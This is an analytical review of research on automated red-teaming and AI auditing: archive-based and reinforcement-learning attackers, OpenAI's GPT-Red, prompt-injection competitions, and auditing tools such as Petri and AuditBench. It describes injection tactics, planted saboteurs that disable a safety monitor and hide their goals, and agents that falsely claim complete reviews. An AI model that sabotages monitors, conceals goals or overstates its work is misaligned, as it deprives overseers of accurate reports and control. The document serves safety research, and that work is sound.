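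Embeddings leave it unclear what makes two attacks different. With an archive, researchers choose in advance which features count as differences. The approach comes from quality-diversity search, which looks for the best solution of each kind. Samvelyan and colleagues applied it to red-teaming in 2024 with Rainbow Teaming, which rewrites attacks without training the attacker.

Suppose an archive has ten kinds of harm as rows and ten styles of attack as columns. Each of its 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. One attempt then goes as follows:

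1. The program selects a stored attack, perhaps one that uses role play to get help with fraud and scores 0.7. It also picks a cell to aim for, such as role play and privacy.
2. A language model changes the attack to suit the new cell.
3. The target answers, the judge scores the new attack at 0.6, and classifiers decide which harm and style it actually represents.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds an attack that scores below 0.6, the new attack takes the place. Otherwise, the program discards it.

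In a single ranking, the new attack would rank below the one it came from. In the archive, it is compared only with other privacy attacks that use role play, so a modestly successful attack can be kept and used as the starting point for later attempts.

But the grid also limits what the search can keep. Suppose another privacy attack uses role play and succeeds only in Swahili, because the target's safety training was mostly in English. This is a separate weakness, but neither axis records language, so both attacks belong in the same cell. If the Swahili attack scores 0.5, the program discards it. If it scores 0.7, it replaces the English one. Either way, the archive keeps only one of the two weaknesses, and the number of filled cells stays the same.

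Adding six languages as a third axis would solve this problem, but it would increase the number of cells from 100 to 600, and someone would first have to suspect that language mattered. Archives therefore keep a search from fixating on a few cells, but they don't prevent the kind of narrowness that worried Gaikwad, where the list itself is incomplete.

### Training attackers to fill the grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* combines an archive with reinforcement learning. Its grid has 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers share the styles between them, and every 400 training steps a program reassigns each style according to which attackers produce it most. An attacker receives instructions to aim for a particular cell, and its reward is

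(probability of the right harm) × (probability of the right style) × (success score)

An attack that succeeds in the wrong style therefore earns little reward. Each cell also stores several attacks for the attackers to practise on, so a new attack doesn't immediately replace the earlier ones.

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The total score is the sum of the best success score from each cell, so the maximum is 154.

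| Method | Cells filled | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 58% | 64.2 |
| Proportional sampling | 74% | 80.2 |
| Imitating examples, with instructions to aim for a cell | 75% | 64.0 |
| *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* | 96% | 102.2 |

The researchers gave all the methods the same number of evaluations and training steps, and repeated the main ones five times. Dividing the total score by the number of filled cells gives about 0.7 for each of the three methods that used reinforcement learning. The new method therefore leads on this target because it fills more cells, and its attacks are no stronger on average. A cell counts as filled even if its best attack scores poorly, so 96% coverage doesn't mean the target failed in 96% of the cells.

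The fourth row suggests that much of the breadth comes from simply telling the attacker which cell to target. An attacker trained only to imitate examples, but given a target cell for each attack, filled as many cells as the proportional sampler did. An attacker with the same kind of training but no target cells filled 60% of them.

This comparison favours the new method, since its attackers trained on the grid used for scoring and the other reinforcement-learning attackers did not. To check whether the result depended on one judge, the researchers had a different model relabel the styles. The new method still scored 96.2, ahead of 71.7 for proportional sampling and 55.4 for plain reinforcement learning. A quirk of the original judge therefore probably doesn't explain the result, but the second judge used the same categories. A test with categories that the attackers had never trained on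 would better measure their breadth in general.

### An attacker for any goal

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at Nvidia released an attacker meant to work towards any goal that someone can describe in words. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, they first had a large language model write specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request for it. Combining these gave 36,220 training prompts. As in Beutel's method, much of the variety comes from the instructions, before any reward for novelty is applied.

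The attacker, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, trained on goals such as eliciting insults and slurs. The researchers then tested it on new goals, such as getting a target to write malware or code that imports non-existent packages. Training raised the best attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on familiar goals and from 21% to 29% on new ones. Language models judged the attacks during training, but ordinary programs judged those on the new goals, so learning to satisfy one judge doesn't fully explain the gain on new goals.

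Training made successful attacks slightly less varied, so the researchers tried adding a reward for differing from a fixed set of attacks that the untrained model had written. In one setting, the reward slightly lowered success on familiar goals but raised it on new ones, and the attacks became more varied than the untrained model's. When the researchers added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it, training collapsed and the attacker almost never succeeded.

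The gain on new goals suggests that variety can help an attacker transfer what it has learned. The diversity reward may have helped by keeping the attacker from specialising too much. Without it, success on some new goals peaked early and then fell while success on familiar ones kept rising. But Padmakumar and colleagues had the resources for only one run of each version, so either the gain or the collapse might not happen again. They also gave success and diversity equal weight throughout, and a smaller weight on diversity might have prevented the collapse.

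The fixed reference set is another weakness. Unlike Hong's bonus, this one doesn't shrink as an attacker repeats itself, so an attacker could move away from the untrained model's attacks once and then keep using the same new idea. The same embedding model determined both the reward and the diversity score. When Padmakumar and colleagues read the attacks, they couldn't identify anything the diversity reward had added.

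### Do wider attacks make a target safer?

A varied set of attacks is most useful to a developer if training the target on them protects it from attacks it hasn't seen. Neither Padmakumar and colleagues nor *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* tested this, but three of the other studies did.

Lee and colleagues trained targets to refuse attacks from their proportional sampler, and the targets then also resisted attacks from other methods based on reinforcement learning. In a larger comparison, Yun and colleagues trained each of four small targets on 1,024 attacks from one method, then tested it on attacks from all the methods. On average, the targets resisted 40% of attacks without this training, 83% after training on attacks from a novelty-rewarded attacker, 91% after training on those from the proportional sampler and 99.7% after training on those from *Active Attacks*.

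Yun and colleagues also tested *Active Attacks* directly against proportional sampling. Attacks from *Active Attacks* succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained to refuse the proportional sampler's attacks. In the other direction, the success rate was 0.07%. Yun and colleagues present this as an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio is so large mainly because the second number is close to zero. A lopsided result is also to be expected because the first round of *Active Attacks* is ordinary proportional sampling. Its final collection should therefore include most of what the ordinary sampler finds, along with attacks that worked on a target already trained to refuse those.

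The more useful finding is that the protection carried over to other models. Yun and colleagues took attacks found on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and used them to train nine others, with up to 70 billion. Models trained on attacks from *Active Attacks* resisted 97% to 99% of the test attacks, while those trained on the proportional sampler's attacks resisted 56% to almost 100%. For all three larger Qwen models, the proportional sampler's attacks gave less protection than the rarely successful attacks of a model that had seen only a few examples. Apparently, a set of effective attacks can be too narrow to protect a model much against other kinds.

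But the test attacks all came from the methods being compared, including the one that supplied the training attacks, so a target could do well by learning to refuse the styles those methods share. A target might also start refusing harmless questions about sensitive subjects. Yun and colleagues found no general loss on six standard benchmarks for one of the targets, but those benchmarks mostly contain science questions, common-sense puzzles and arithmetic, which wouldn't reveal such refusals.

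Zhao and colleagues' test is smaller but more direct, because they used three collections of attacks that other researchers had assembled. They trained a target on ordinary instructions and refusals of attacks from one method. Training on attacks from their own method gave more protection than training on attacks from Hong's, even though both attackers succeeded about 69% of the time. Training on attacks from plain reinforcement learning, which succeeded most often, gave the least. This is good evidence that variety itself protected the target, since higher success rates did not bring more protection. However, the target was a version of GPT-2, and a model that already refuses most attacks may gain much less.

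## Does training against varied opponents keep an attacker broad?

Novelty rewards change what an attacker is rewarded for, and archives change which of its attacks are kept. A developer can also vary the attacker's opponents. If several defenders have different weaknesses, an attacker that always uses the same trick will lose to some of them. OpenAI tried this on a large scale with GPT-Red, the automated red-teamer it announced in July 2026.

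### How GPT-Red and its defenders train

OpenAI built GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, then its best model. Training the attacker took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent products. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and its opponents train at the same time. According to the technical paper, *GPT-Red*, one round goes as follows:

1. A program chooses a defender, an ordinary task for it, a goal for the attacker and the place where the attacker may write, such as the body of an email.
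2. GPT-Red tries attacks on the defender, observes the results and revises them. It then submits one.
3. Programs and language models check that the attack follows the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
4. The defender comes across the attack while doing its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting it and finishing the task.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

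The second step could encourage fixation, because earlier attempts stay in the context while GPT-Red writes the next one. OpenAI compared building on earlier attempts with making independent ones, using an attacker whose weights didn't change. With the same number of queries to the defender, the attacker broke more test cases when it built on earlier attempts, and more queries widened the gap. So learning from its failures helped this attacker more than starting fresh, at least for finding one attack that works.

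OpenAI made most of the training scenarios from tasks it already used to train its models, such as web research, reading email and writing code. In many scenarios, GPT-Red hides instructions in text or images that the defender will read. In others, it writes to the defender directly and tries to get the defender to break a developer's rule or help with something dangerous. This is a wide range, but OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, long conversations and requests for dangerous help.

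The validity checks matter because an attacker rewarded for any success will also find successes that no real attacker could achieve. Someone who plants text on a web page controls part of that page, but not the search tool that retrieves it. If GPT-Red could edit the tool's other output, it might seem to discover many new kinds of attack that posed no threat. When attacks seek dangerous help, OpenAI also rejects those that already contain the forbidden content, such as a request to translate it.

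Some false successes still get through. In one published example, the defender was told not to use symbols. An attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checking program counted the reply as a violation. OpenAI says its attackers commonly target such ambiguities.

### One defender or several?

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI reports that adding more defenders, especially ones that were good at resisting different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to look for each defender's particular weakness. It does not give a measure of variety for either kind of training.

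Even a single defender puts some pressure on the attacker to change strategies if the defender learns quickly enough. In a smaller experiment with one defender, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped. OpenAI says the dips came when the defender learned to resist a strategy, after which the attacker moved on to another. This works like the extinction problem in the water jar experiments, where the familiar method stops working. Tava's defenders learned too slowly to have that effect.

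But an attacker can use many strategies over the course of training and still use only one at a time. Later versions of this attacker were better than earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender. They may still have lost the old strategies, since one powerful new attack could break all the earlier defenders.

OpenAI also trained attackers against defenders that didn't learn. These attackers improved mainly against the defender they had practised on and were more likely to become repetitive. This fits with how Tava's attacker narrowed early when its defender was frozen.

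An attacker trained against a single defender can still develop new strategies. Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, alternated between training an attacker and training one defender, using the same GRPO method as Tava. They report that the attacker developed combinations of strategies it hadn't seen before. However, it had first been trained on examples of 20 ways to rewrite a request, so it started with more variety than most attackers. It could also have developed a new combination and then used it almost every time.

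### Attacks fitted to nine defenders

The best measured evidence that GPT-Red varies its attacks comes from an early training run against nine defenders, none of which learned during the run. OpenAI took the attacks that worked on each defender and tried them on the other eight. Some failed, and OpenAI concludes that GPT-Red had learned to study its opponents and tailor its attacks to them.

This is good evidence that GPT-Red wasn't relying on one attack that worked against everything, but it is weaker evidence of breadth. The test compares attacks on different models, while a developer about to release a model needs varied attacks on that one. If GPT-Red had a different trick for each defender, and only one, its attacks would never transfer and it would look perfectly adaptable, but it would find only one weakness in each model. An attacker with twenty tricks that worked on all nine defenders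 would look much less adaptable, but would be far more useful to a developer.

Attacks can also fail to transfer because some defenders are stronger than others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from a public competition. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Almost none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The Qwen3 VL attacks may have been weaker attacks of the same general kind. Two defenders that each resisted the attacks that broke the other would be more convincing evidence that different defenders require different kinds of attack.

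Attacks can also fail to transfer by chance. Many attacks in the competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the *same* model, so some would fail to transfer even if all the defenders were identical.

OpenAI's other statements about variety are qualitative. Its researchers read GPT-Red's attacks and found them very diverse, even within a single scenario. They also found that it readily followed suggestions about which strategies to use. The paper *GPT-Red* includes eight randomly chosen examples. At least three imitate the defender's reasoning, and others pose as technical notices. These examples are consistent with both real variety and a favourite strategy, and eight are too few to tell how common either is.

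OpenAI wanted one varied attacker instead of many specialised ones. But several of the test sets it used to represent different kinds of attack came from separate attackers, each of which had specialised in one kind. Some of the breadth in OpenAI's testing therefore comes from using several attackers.

### GPT-Red against people

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers, using scenarios from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied. In that 2025 competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents built on 13 models. Each scenario specified the user's task, where the instructions would be hidden, and the harmful action the attacker had to make the agent take. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to conceal what had happened.

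OpenAI made its own copy of these scenarios, which GPT-Red had not trained on, and used GPT-5.1 as the target. Its announcement, *GPT-Red*, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and people in 13%. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to submit an attack without testing it first, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target. Part of GPT-Red's lead therefore probably comes from repeated testing, although people could also see how a model responded before they submitted an attack.

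The 13% may come from rerunning a selection of human attacks in OpenAI's copy. It's too low to be the share of scenarios that people as a group broke in the original competition, since they broke even Claude Opus 4.5, the model they did worst against, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%). It's also higher than their success rate per attempt, which was at most 8.5% for any model. GPT-5.1 joined the competition late and received fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red clearly did better than a typical human attack, but it's less clear how it compares with all the participants' attacks combined.

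This distinction mattered in an earlier comparison, in which an automated search did much worse than a group of people but beat two of the three individuals it could be compared with. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested the search and the people in 29 scenarios, each of which paired a model with a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the best of them succeeded in 75%.

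Nasr and colleagues caution that an average can make people look weaker than they are, because most human attempts may come from beginners or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly. The comparison may also understate the search, since hundreds of people could try a scenario independently while the search had only one run of up to 800 queries. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped, because results varied a lot between runs.

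Their search already guarded against repetition by keeping an archive with cells for attacks of different lengths and degrees of diversity. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the stored attacks. In a brief look at the results, the researchers noticed many strategies but none that was completely new. GPT-Red came later and was trained much more heavily, so we can't infer much from the 2025 result about whether a group of people would still beat it.

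Individual people repeat themselves too. Dziemian and colleagues searched for groups of successful attacks that differed from each other by only a few words and worked in several scenarios. One person wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Reusing a successful attack is sensible in a competition with prizes, but it means that much of the variety in the results came from having many participants, even though the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity.

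### Who finds the scenarios?

In both comparisons, the attackers received finished scenarios. They had to find wording that would work, but they didn't have to discover which channel could be used to attack an agent or which action would cause harm. Neither comparison had a way to give credit for noticing, as a person might, that an assistant reads a source of outside text nobody has thought to test.

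OpenAI acknowledges this limit in a footnote to its result, where it writes that people may "find novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". The same limit applies to its most realistic demonstration, in which GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent, including cancelling another customer's order. GPT-Red had never trained on this system, but people had chosen it, described it and set the goals.

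Penetration testing, in which people or programs look for ways to break into a computer network, comes closer to open-ended discovery. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had professionals and AI agents search the same large network. Together the professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, but none of them found more than 13, so even the most successful missed almost three quarters. Most of the professionals found the same two vulnerabilities, while most of the others were each found by only one or two people.

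The professionals reported vulnerabilities throughout their allotted time, whereas most of the agents declared themselves finished early, one in under 20 minutes. These agents resemble the chess players who stopped looking for a shorter win after a few seconds. Newer agents may well persist for longer, and a network is different from a language model, but the study shows that comparisons with finished scenarios don't test whether an attacker can find vulnerabilities on its own. An attacker could do very well on any vulnerability it was told to look for and still miss most of the ones on the network.

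The instructions people give an automated attacker also influence what it looks for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then tested 45 sets of instructions with the same attacker. Instructions about physical harm, for example, could name only that broad area, a narrower kind of harm within it, or one specific danger. The broadest and the most specific instructions produced higher success rates than those in between. Including examples of harm was associated with higher success rates, and including explicit definitions with lower ones.

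Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". Their experiment measured how often attacks succeeded, not how many kinds of harm they revealed, so this conclusion is more an argument than a finding. It is plausible, because an attacker told to look for one kind of harm has little reason to report another. Training against many defenders wouldn't change this if every scenario left out the same harm.

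OpenAI still uses people alongside its automated attackers. While testing GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 hours of chip time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, which work on many requests. It also had human experts and outside testers look for gaps with a range of approaches. For the later GPT-6 Astra, it again combined its newest automated attackers with internal and external testing.

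### Protection against other attacks

If GPT-Red's attacks are broad enough, a model trained on them should also resist attacks from other sources. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also excluded some sets of tasks, and all coding-agent tasks, from this training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these tests and 89% in the best one. OpenAI reports that the model lost no ordinary abilities and attributes the improvement to better resistance rather than to refusing legitimate requests.

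These tests show that the protection extends to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but all the attacks came from GPT-Red. Human attacks are a better test of whether the protection extends to other attackers. After OpenAI corrected a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 had resisted every attack in a set from the 2025 competition.

That is encouraging, but the participants wrote those attacks for older models and could not adapt them. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences with attackers that could adapt, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. In the originally reported results for most of these defences, attacks had almost never succeeded. Against one defence, a model trained to resist prompt injection, a fixed set of attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

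GPT-Red succeeded less than 4% of the time when OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios. Because GPT-Red could adapt, this is stronger evidence than the old human attacks provide, but GPT-5.6 had already been trained against GPT-Red. A new attacker that uses different methods might succeed more often, as might GPT-Red after more training against GPT-5.6.

It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from variety. GPT-5.6 differs from its predecessors in many ways besides its practice with GPT-Red. In a more controlled experiment, OpenAI trained defenders against either a learning attacker or fixed ones, some of which could test their attacks first. The defender that faced the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most resistant to new attacks. This is good evidence for letting the attacker learn, but the gain may not come from variety, because a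 learning attacker is stronger as well as possibly more varied.

OpenAI could separate the two by training one attacker against a single defender and another against many, then using equally successful attacks from each to train two copies of the same model. If the copy trained on the second attacker's attacks resisted unfamiliar human attackers better, variety would be the likely reason. Zhao and colleagues came close to this test with a small target, and variety did seem to help.

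## How much do auditing agents miss?

GPT-Red received a goal with every scenario, but an auditing agent often starts without one. Researchers can't easily tell how much such an agent misses, because nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's failures. Instead, they plant behaviours in a model for the agent to find, or record what the agent looked at.

### What the seeds allow

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Every Petri conversation starts from a seed instruction. The auditor then runs the conversation, and a judge scores it from 0 to 1 on each kind of behaviour. In one scenario from Anthropic's case study, the target works as an agent inside a fictional company and gets a routine job, such as summarising documents. Evidence of wrongdoing is deep among the files.

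The auditor is free to invent details that the seed leaves out, and this can reveal unexpected behaviour. For example, some targets tried to report the company even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. But a conversation about corporate misconduct is unlikely to show whether the target favours one country's interests in policy discussions, so someone has to write another seed to test for that.

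The average scores depend on the seeds too. Suppose 5 of 111 seeds give the target a reason to lie, and it lies and scores 1 on each of those but scores 0 on the rest. Its average for deception is then 5/111, or about 0.045. With ten such seeds, the same model would average about 0.09. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) therefore treats the scores as useful mainly for comparing models.

That release added 70 seeds, for a total of 181. The new scenarios include AI agents that could collude and a target with private information that could clear someone's name. Two different auditor models ran every seed, so each target had 362 conversations but only 181 starting points.

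Anthropic recommends brainstorming widely, then dropping draft seeds that seem redundant or unlikely to produce a useful signal. It also suggests sometimes trying the drafts on older models, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to check that a seed works, but a seed that targets a failure found only in newer models would look useless on an older one.

A good seed can also fail because the target never engages with the opportunity to misbehave. Models often recognise tests and behave better in them, so Anthropic made these opportunities less obvious and moved them later in the conversation. Some targets then missed or ignored them. A clean transcript could therefore mean that the target noticed an opportunity and didn't take it, or that it never noticed one.

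### Fourteen planted behaviours

AuditBench makes it possible to measure how much an agent misses. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of the 14 behaviours in four models. They trained two on example conversations and two on fictional documents describing the behaviour, and used a weaker and a stronger method to train the models not to confess. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could write up to 25,000 tokens before giving ten guesses, and succeeded if at least one was correct. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set.

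In text completion, one of the agent's tools, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. The target can also write the user's side of a conversation, or continue an answer that the agent has started. Honesty steering, another tool, changes the target's internal activity to make its answers more honest.

| Added to ordinary chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
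| Text completion, user messages or supplied first words, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with a helper writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User messages, with a helper writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplied first words, with a helper writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The helper was also Claude Haiku 4.5, so the investigator could probably have written varied prompts itself, but it often didn't try. In two thirds of the investigations that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. The helper also wrote 20 or 100 prompts at a time, so some of the gain could come from the number of prompts rather than their variety. Separating the two would require a comparison in which the helper writes 100 similar prompts.

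The gains came mostly from the models trained on documents. With the helper, text completion found the behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of those models. It may have worked so well because these models can reproduce the documents about their own behaviour when asked to continue a text. For models trained on conversations and then given the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

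The helper's prompts did give the agent one idea it rarely had on its own, which was to pose as an Anthropic researcher to bring out the praise reserved for them. When the target had to write user messages for many different settings, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one model and 14 of 16 of another. The new hypothesis came from the target, which may be a better source of ideas than a stuck investigator told to think harder.

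Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, so a current investigator might well find more. The 35.5% also averages very unequal results. With ordinary chat alone, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations. It found opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 investigations of one model.

### When extra evidence made the agent worse

Summaries from Petri lowered the agent's success rate, which is odd because they gave it more information about the target. Sheshadri and colleagues had run Petri on every model with 106 seeds, three times each. The agent could read summaries of the 50 transcripts with the highest combined scores for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and could open the full transcripts.

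The summaries greatly changed which behaviours the agent found. It identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 investigations with the summaries, compared with 17 without them. But it identified the concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 with the summaries, compared with 60 without them.

This looks like the designers who copied features of a flawed coffee cup. It is also better evidence of fixation than most studies of language models offer, because the same agent investigated the same models with and without the misleading material. The animal-welfare behaviour clearly wasn't too hard for it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that Petri's default seeds, which mostly concern sabotage and other high-stakes situations, are a poor match for the planted behaviours. In about half of the investigations that used the summaries, the agent tested ideas taken from Petri,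 such as self-preservation, which it almost never raised otherwise.

However, agents that read the summaries also questioned the target only about a third as often. That alone could have made them miss things, whichever ideas they had in mind. Asking fewer questions might even have seemed reasonable to an agent that already had the results of about 318 conversations. If so, the agent trusted a poor source too much, which isn't quite the same as fixating on an idea.

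Some failures came from misreading the evidence, not from searching too narrowly. One planted behaviour makes the target increasingly peppy over a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

Fewer questions alone can't easily explain the interest in self-preservation, so fixation probably played some part. Researchers could measure it by having the agent write down its own guesses before it sees the summaries. If it then kept its good guesses about animal welfare, early exposure to the summaries would be the likely cause.

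### Pooling separate investigations

Starting several agents from scratch should help if each one tends to get stuck on its first idea. Anthropic tried this in 2025 on a model with a hidden goal. The investigator agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools that examine its internal workings. It found the goal in 13% of attempts. Anthropic had previously given the same problem to four teams of human researchers, and three solved it.

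After noticing that the agent fixated on early hypotheses, the researchers ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine the findings. This raised the success rate to 42%. If each investigation independently has a 13% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − 0.87ⁿ

This is 43% for four investigations and 75% for ten. So if the outer agent had many more than four, it probably discarded some correct answers. It had to choose among conflicting findings, and a wrong idea shared by several investigators can look more convincing than a correct idea that only one had.

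Pooling also helps little when every investigator has almost no chance of success. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that evidence from research agents is correlated when they share weights and methods. Fifty clean audits by copies of one model are therefore weaker evidence than fifty by unrelated investigators. The 42% may also be too high, because the researchers developed the agent on the same model they used to test it.

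Another of the 2025 agents searched broadly from the start, running hundreds of conversations in parallel. It brought out 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had already described, and 88% of its attempts worked. The success rates aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that guessing what to look for is the hardest part of an open-ended audit.

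### Evidence lost in the summary

In a January 2026 test, a person and an auditing agent together caught three saboteurs, but the agent alone would have caught only one. Treutlein and colleagues ran Petri on the three saboteurs and two harmless models with the settings from a real Anthropic audit, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds.

One saboteur was trained on examples of blatant sabotage. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs so that the monitor could no longer detect anything. The other two were trained on subtler examples but still sometimes gave themselves away. One of these two wrote in its reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

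Petri's overall report and average scores exposed only the blatant saboteur. The transcripts also contained evidence against the other saboteurs, and the summaries and scores of individual transcripts almost always flagged it, but it was lost when the agent combined thousands of results. If ten of 2,100 transcripts score 1 instead of 0, the average rises by less than 0.005, and even the harmless models in this test behaved erratically enough to hide a difference that small.

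The human auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours and found most of the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The scores for bizarre behaviour were especially useful. More seeds might not have helped the agent, because any extra conversations unrelated to sabotage would have diluted the average further.

In one respect, the test was harder than a normal audit. The production version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less than the two harmless models, and all three saboteurs would have stood out against it. But a developer can't count on a new model being so well behaved.

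An audit can therefore fail because the agent never looks in the right place, misreads what it finds, or leaves the finding out of the final summary. More varied seeds could fix the first problem, but the second requires better judgment, and the summary should include a few extreme cases instead of averaging them with the rest.

### Files that agents never opened

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often agents skip material they were asked to review and how often they miss something in the material they do see. They asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service. Every set was small enough to fit in the model's context. A file counted as covered if the agent saw at least one line of it that appeared nowhere else.

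By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. In 80.4% of those reviews, the final report was misleading. In about half of the incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another quarter it didn't mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen every line needed to identify them, and 1.8% when they hadn't. Together with the total number of misses, these rates imply that agents had not read all the necessary evidence for about four in five of the defects they missed.

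Agents that covered every file still missed 32.4% of the defects, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a complete review. A file counted as covered if the agent had seen at least one line of it, and in 17.8% of the reviews that covered every file, the agent had seen less than half of the lines.

When the researchers required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, more reviews covered every file. Delegation did not make the models more honest about the reviews that remained incomplete. Depending on the model, they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of those reviews.

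An auditing agent that reads thousands of transcripts has a similar job, so it could have the same problem. But these percentages shouldn't be applied directly to audits, because Smyth and colleagues designed demanding tasks after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The results also aren't evidence of fixation, since no familiar idea drew the agents away from the unread files. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look complete, but they didn't test this.

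*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker example from cloud security. In one task, Claude Code checked 40 of a company's roughly 5,000 storage areas (buckets) and reported that none of the company's buckets had an access policy. But 65 of them had a policy that, at least on paper, let anyone read their contents. Even a random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time, so the agent had no basis for its claim. It mentioned its sample size only in data attached to the answer.

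Goldberg and colleagues work for a company that was comparing its own product with these agents, and they did not measure how often this happens. Still, the example shows why a clean audit report should include what the agent examined as well as what it found.

### People auditing with AI help

The person in the blind audit made up for the agent's poor summary. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) studied less experienced auditors in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. They gave 71 students 12 minutes to look for failures in a shopping assistant on their own, and another 12 minutes with AI that suggested attacks, flagged possible failures and drafted reports. About half of the students used the AI first.

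| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per person | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Attack strategies tried per person | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure targeted per person | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Median number of people who tried each strategy | 10 | 21.5 |

The AI broadened what each student tried, although the small rise in types of failure could be due to chance. It didn't broaden the group's range, because the students had collectively reached every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' list without it.

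That result depends on having 71 people. Without AI help, only two students tried each of the two rarest strategies, so a random team of ten would miss a given one of them about 74% of the time. With AI help, each strategy was tried by at least four students, so a team of ten would miss any given strategy at most 54% of the time. AI suggestions could therefore help a small team try a wider range of strategies, even though they did not do so for this large group.

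The AI that suggested attacks worked from the same list of strategies that the researchers used to measure breadth. If its suggestions kept students from thinking of strategies outside the list, these figures wouldn't show it.

There is some evidence that the suggestions had this kind of effect. Six students described becoming anchored on them, and one started writing prompts in a similar style after using a few of the AI's prompts. Others said the suggestions gave them a starting point when they had no ideas. Attacks that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when AI help was available and 4.4% when it wasn't, so the students may have learned something useful from the examples. But they chose when to write their own attacks, which makes this comparison less reliable.

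Students seldom challenged the AI's judgment. The AI flagged a failure in 275 of 310 exchanges, even though only 51 of the attacks counted as successful. In 264 of the flagged exchanges, the student recorded the same type of failure as the AI. Students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

These were beginners in a hurry, and an experienced auditor might be more sceptical. But the auditor in the blind test caught two of the saboteurs only by reading the transcripts instead of relying on the agent's summary. Keeping a person in the process helps much less if that person approves whatever the agent writes.

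### Planted and natural behaviours

The success rates on AuditBench don't measure what share of a real model's failures an agent would find. Planted behaviours may be easier to detect, because narrow extra training leaves recognisable traces in a model. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that behaviours that develop more diffusely would be harder to audit. Similarly, the auditing agent got some of the saboteurs to incriminate themselves by supplying the first words of their answers. That technique might not work on a model that acquired its goal in another way.

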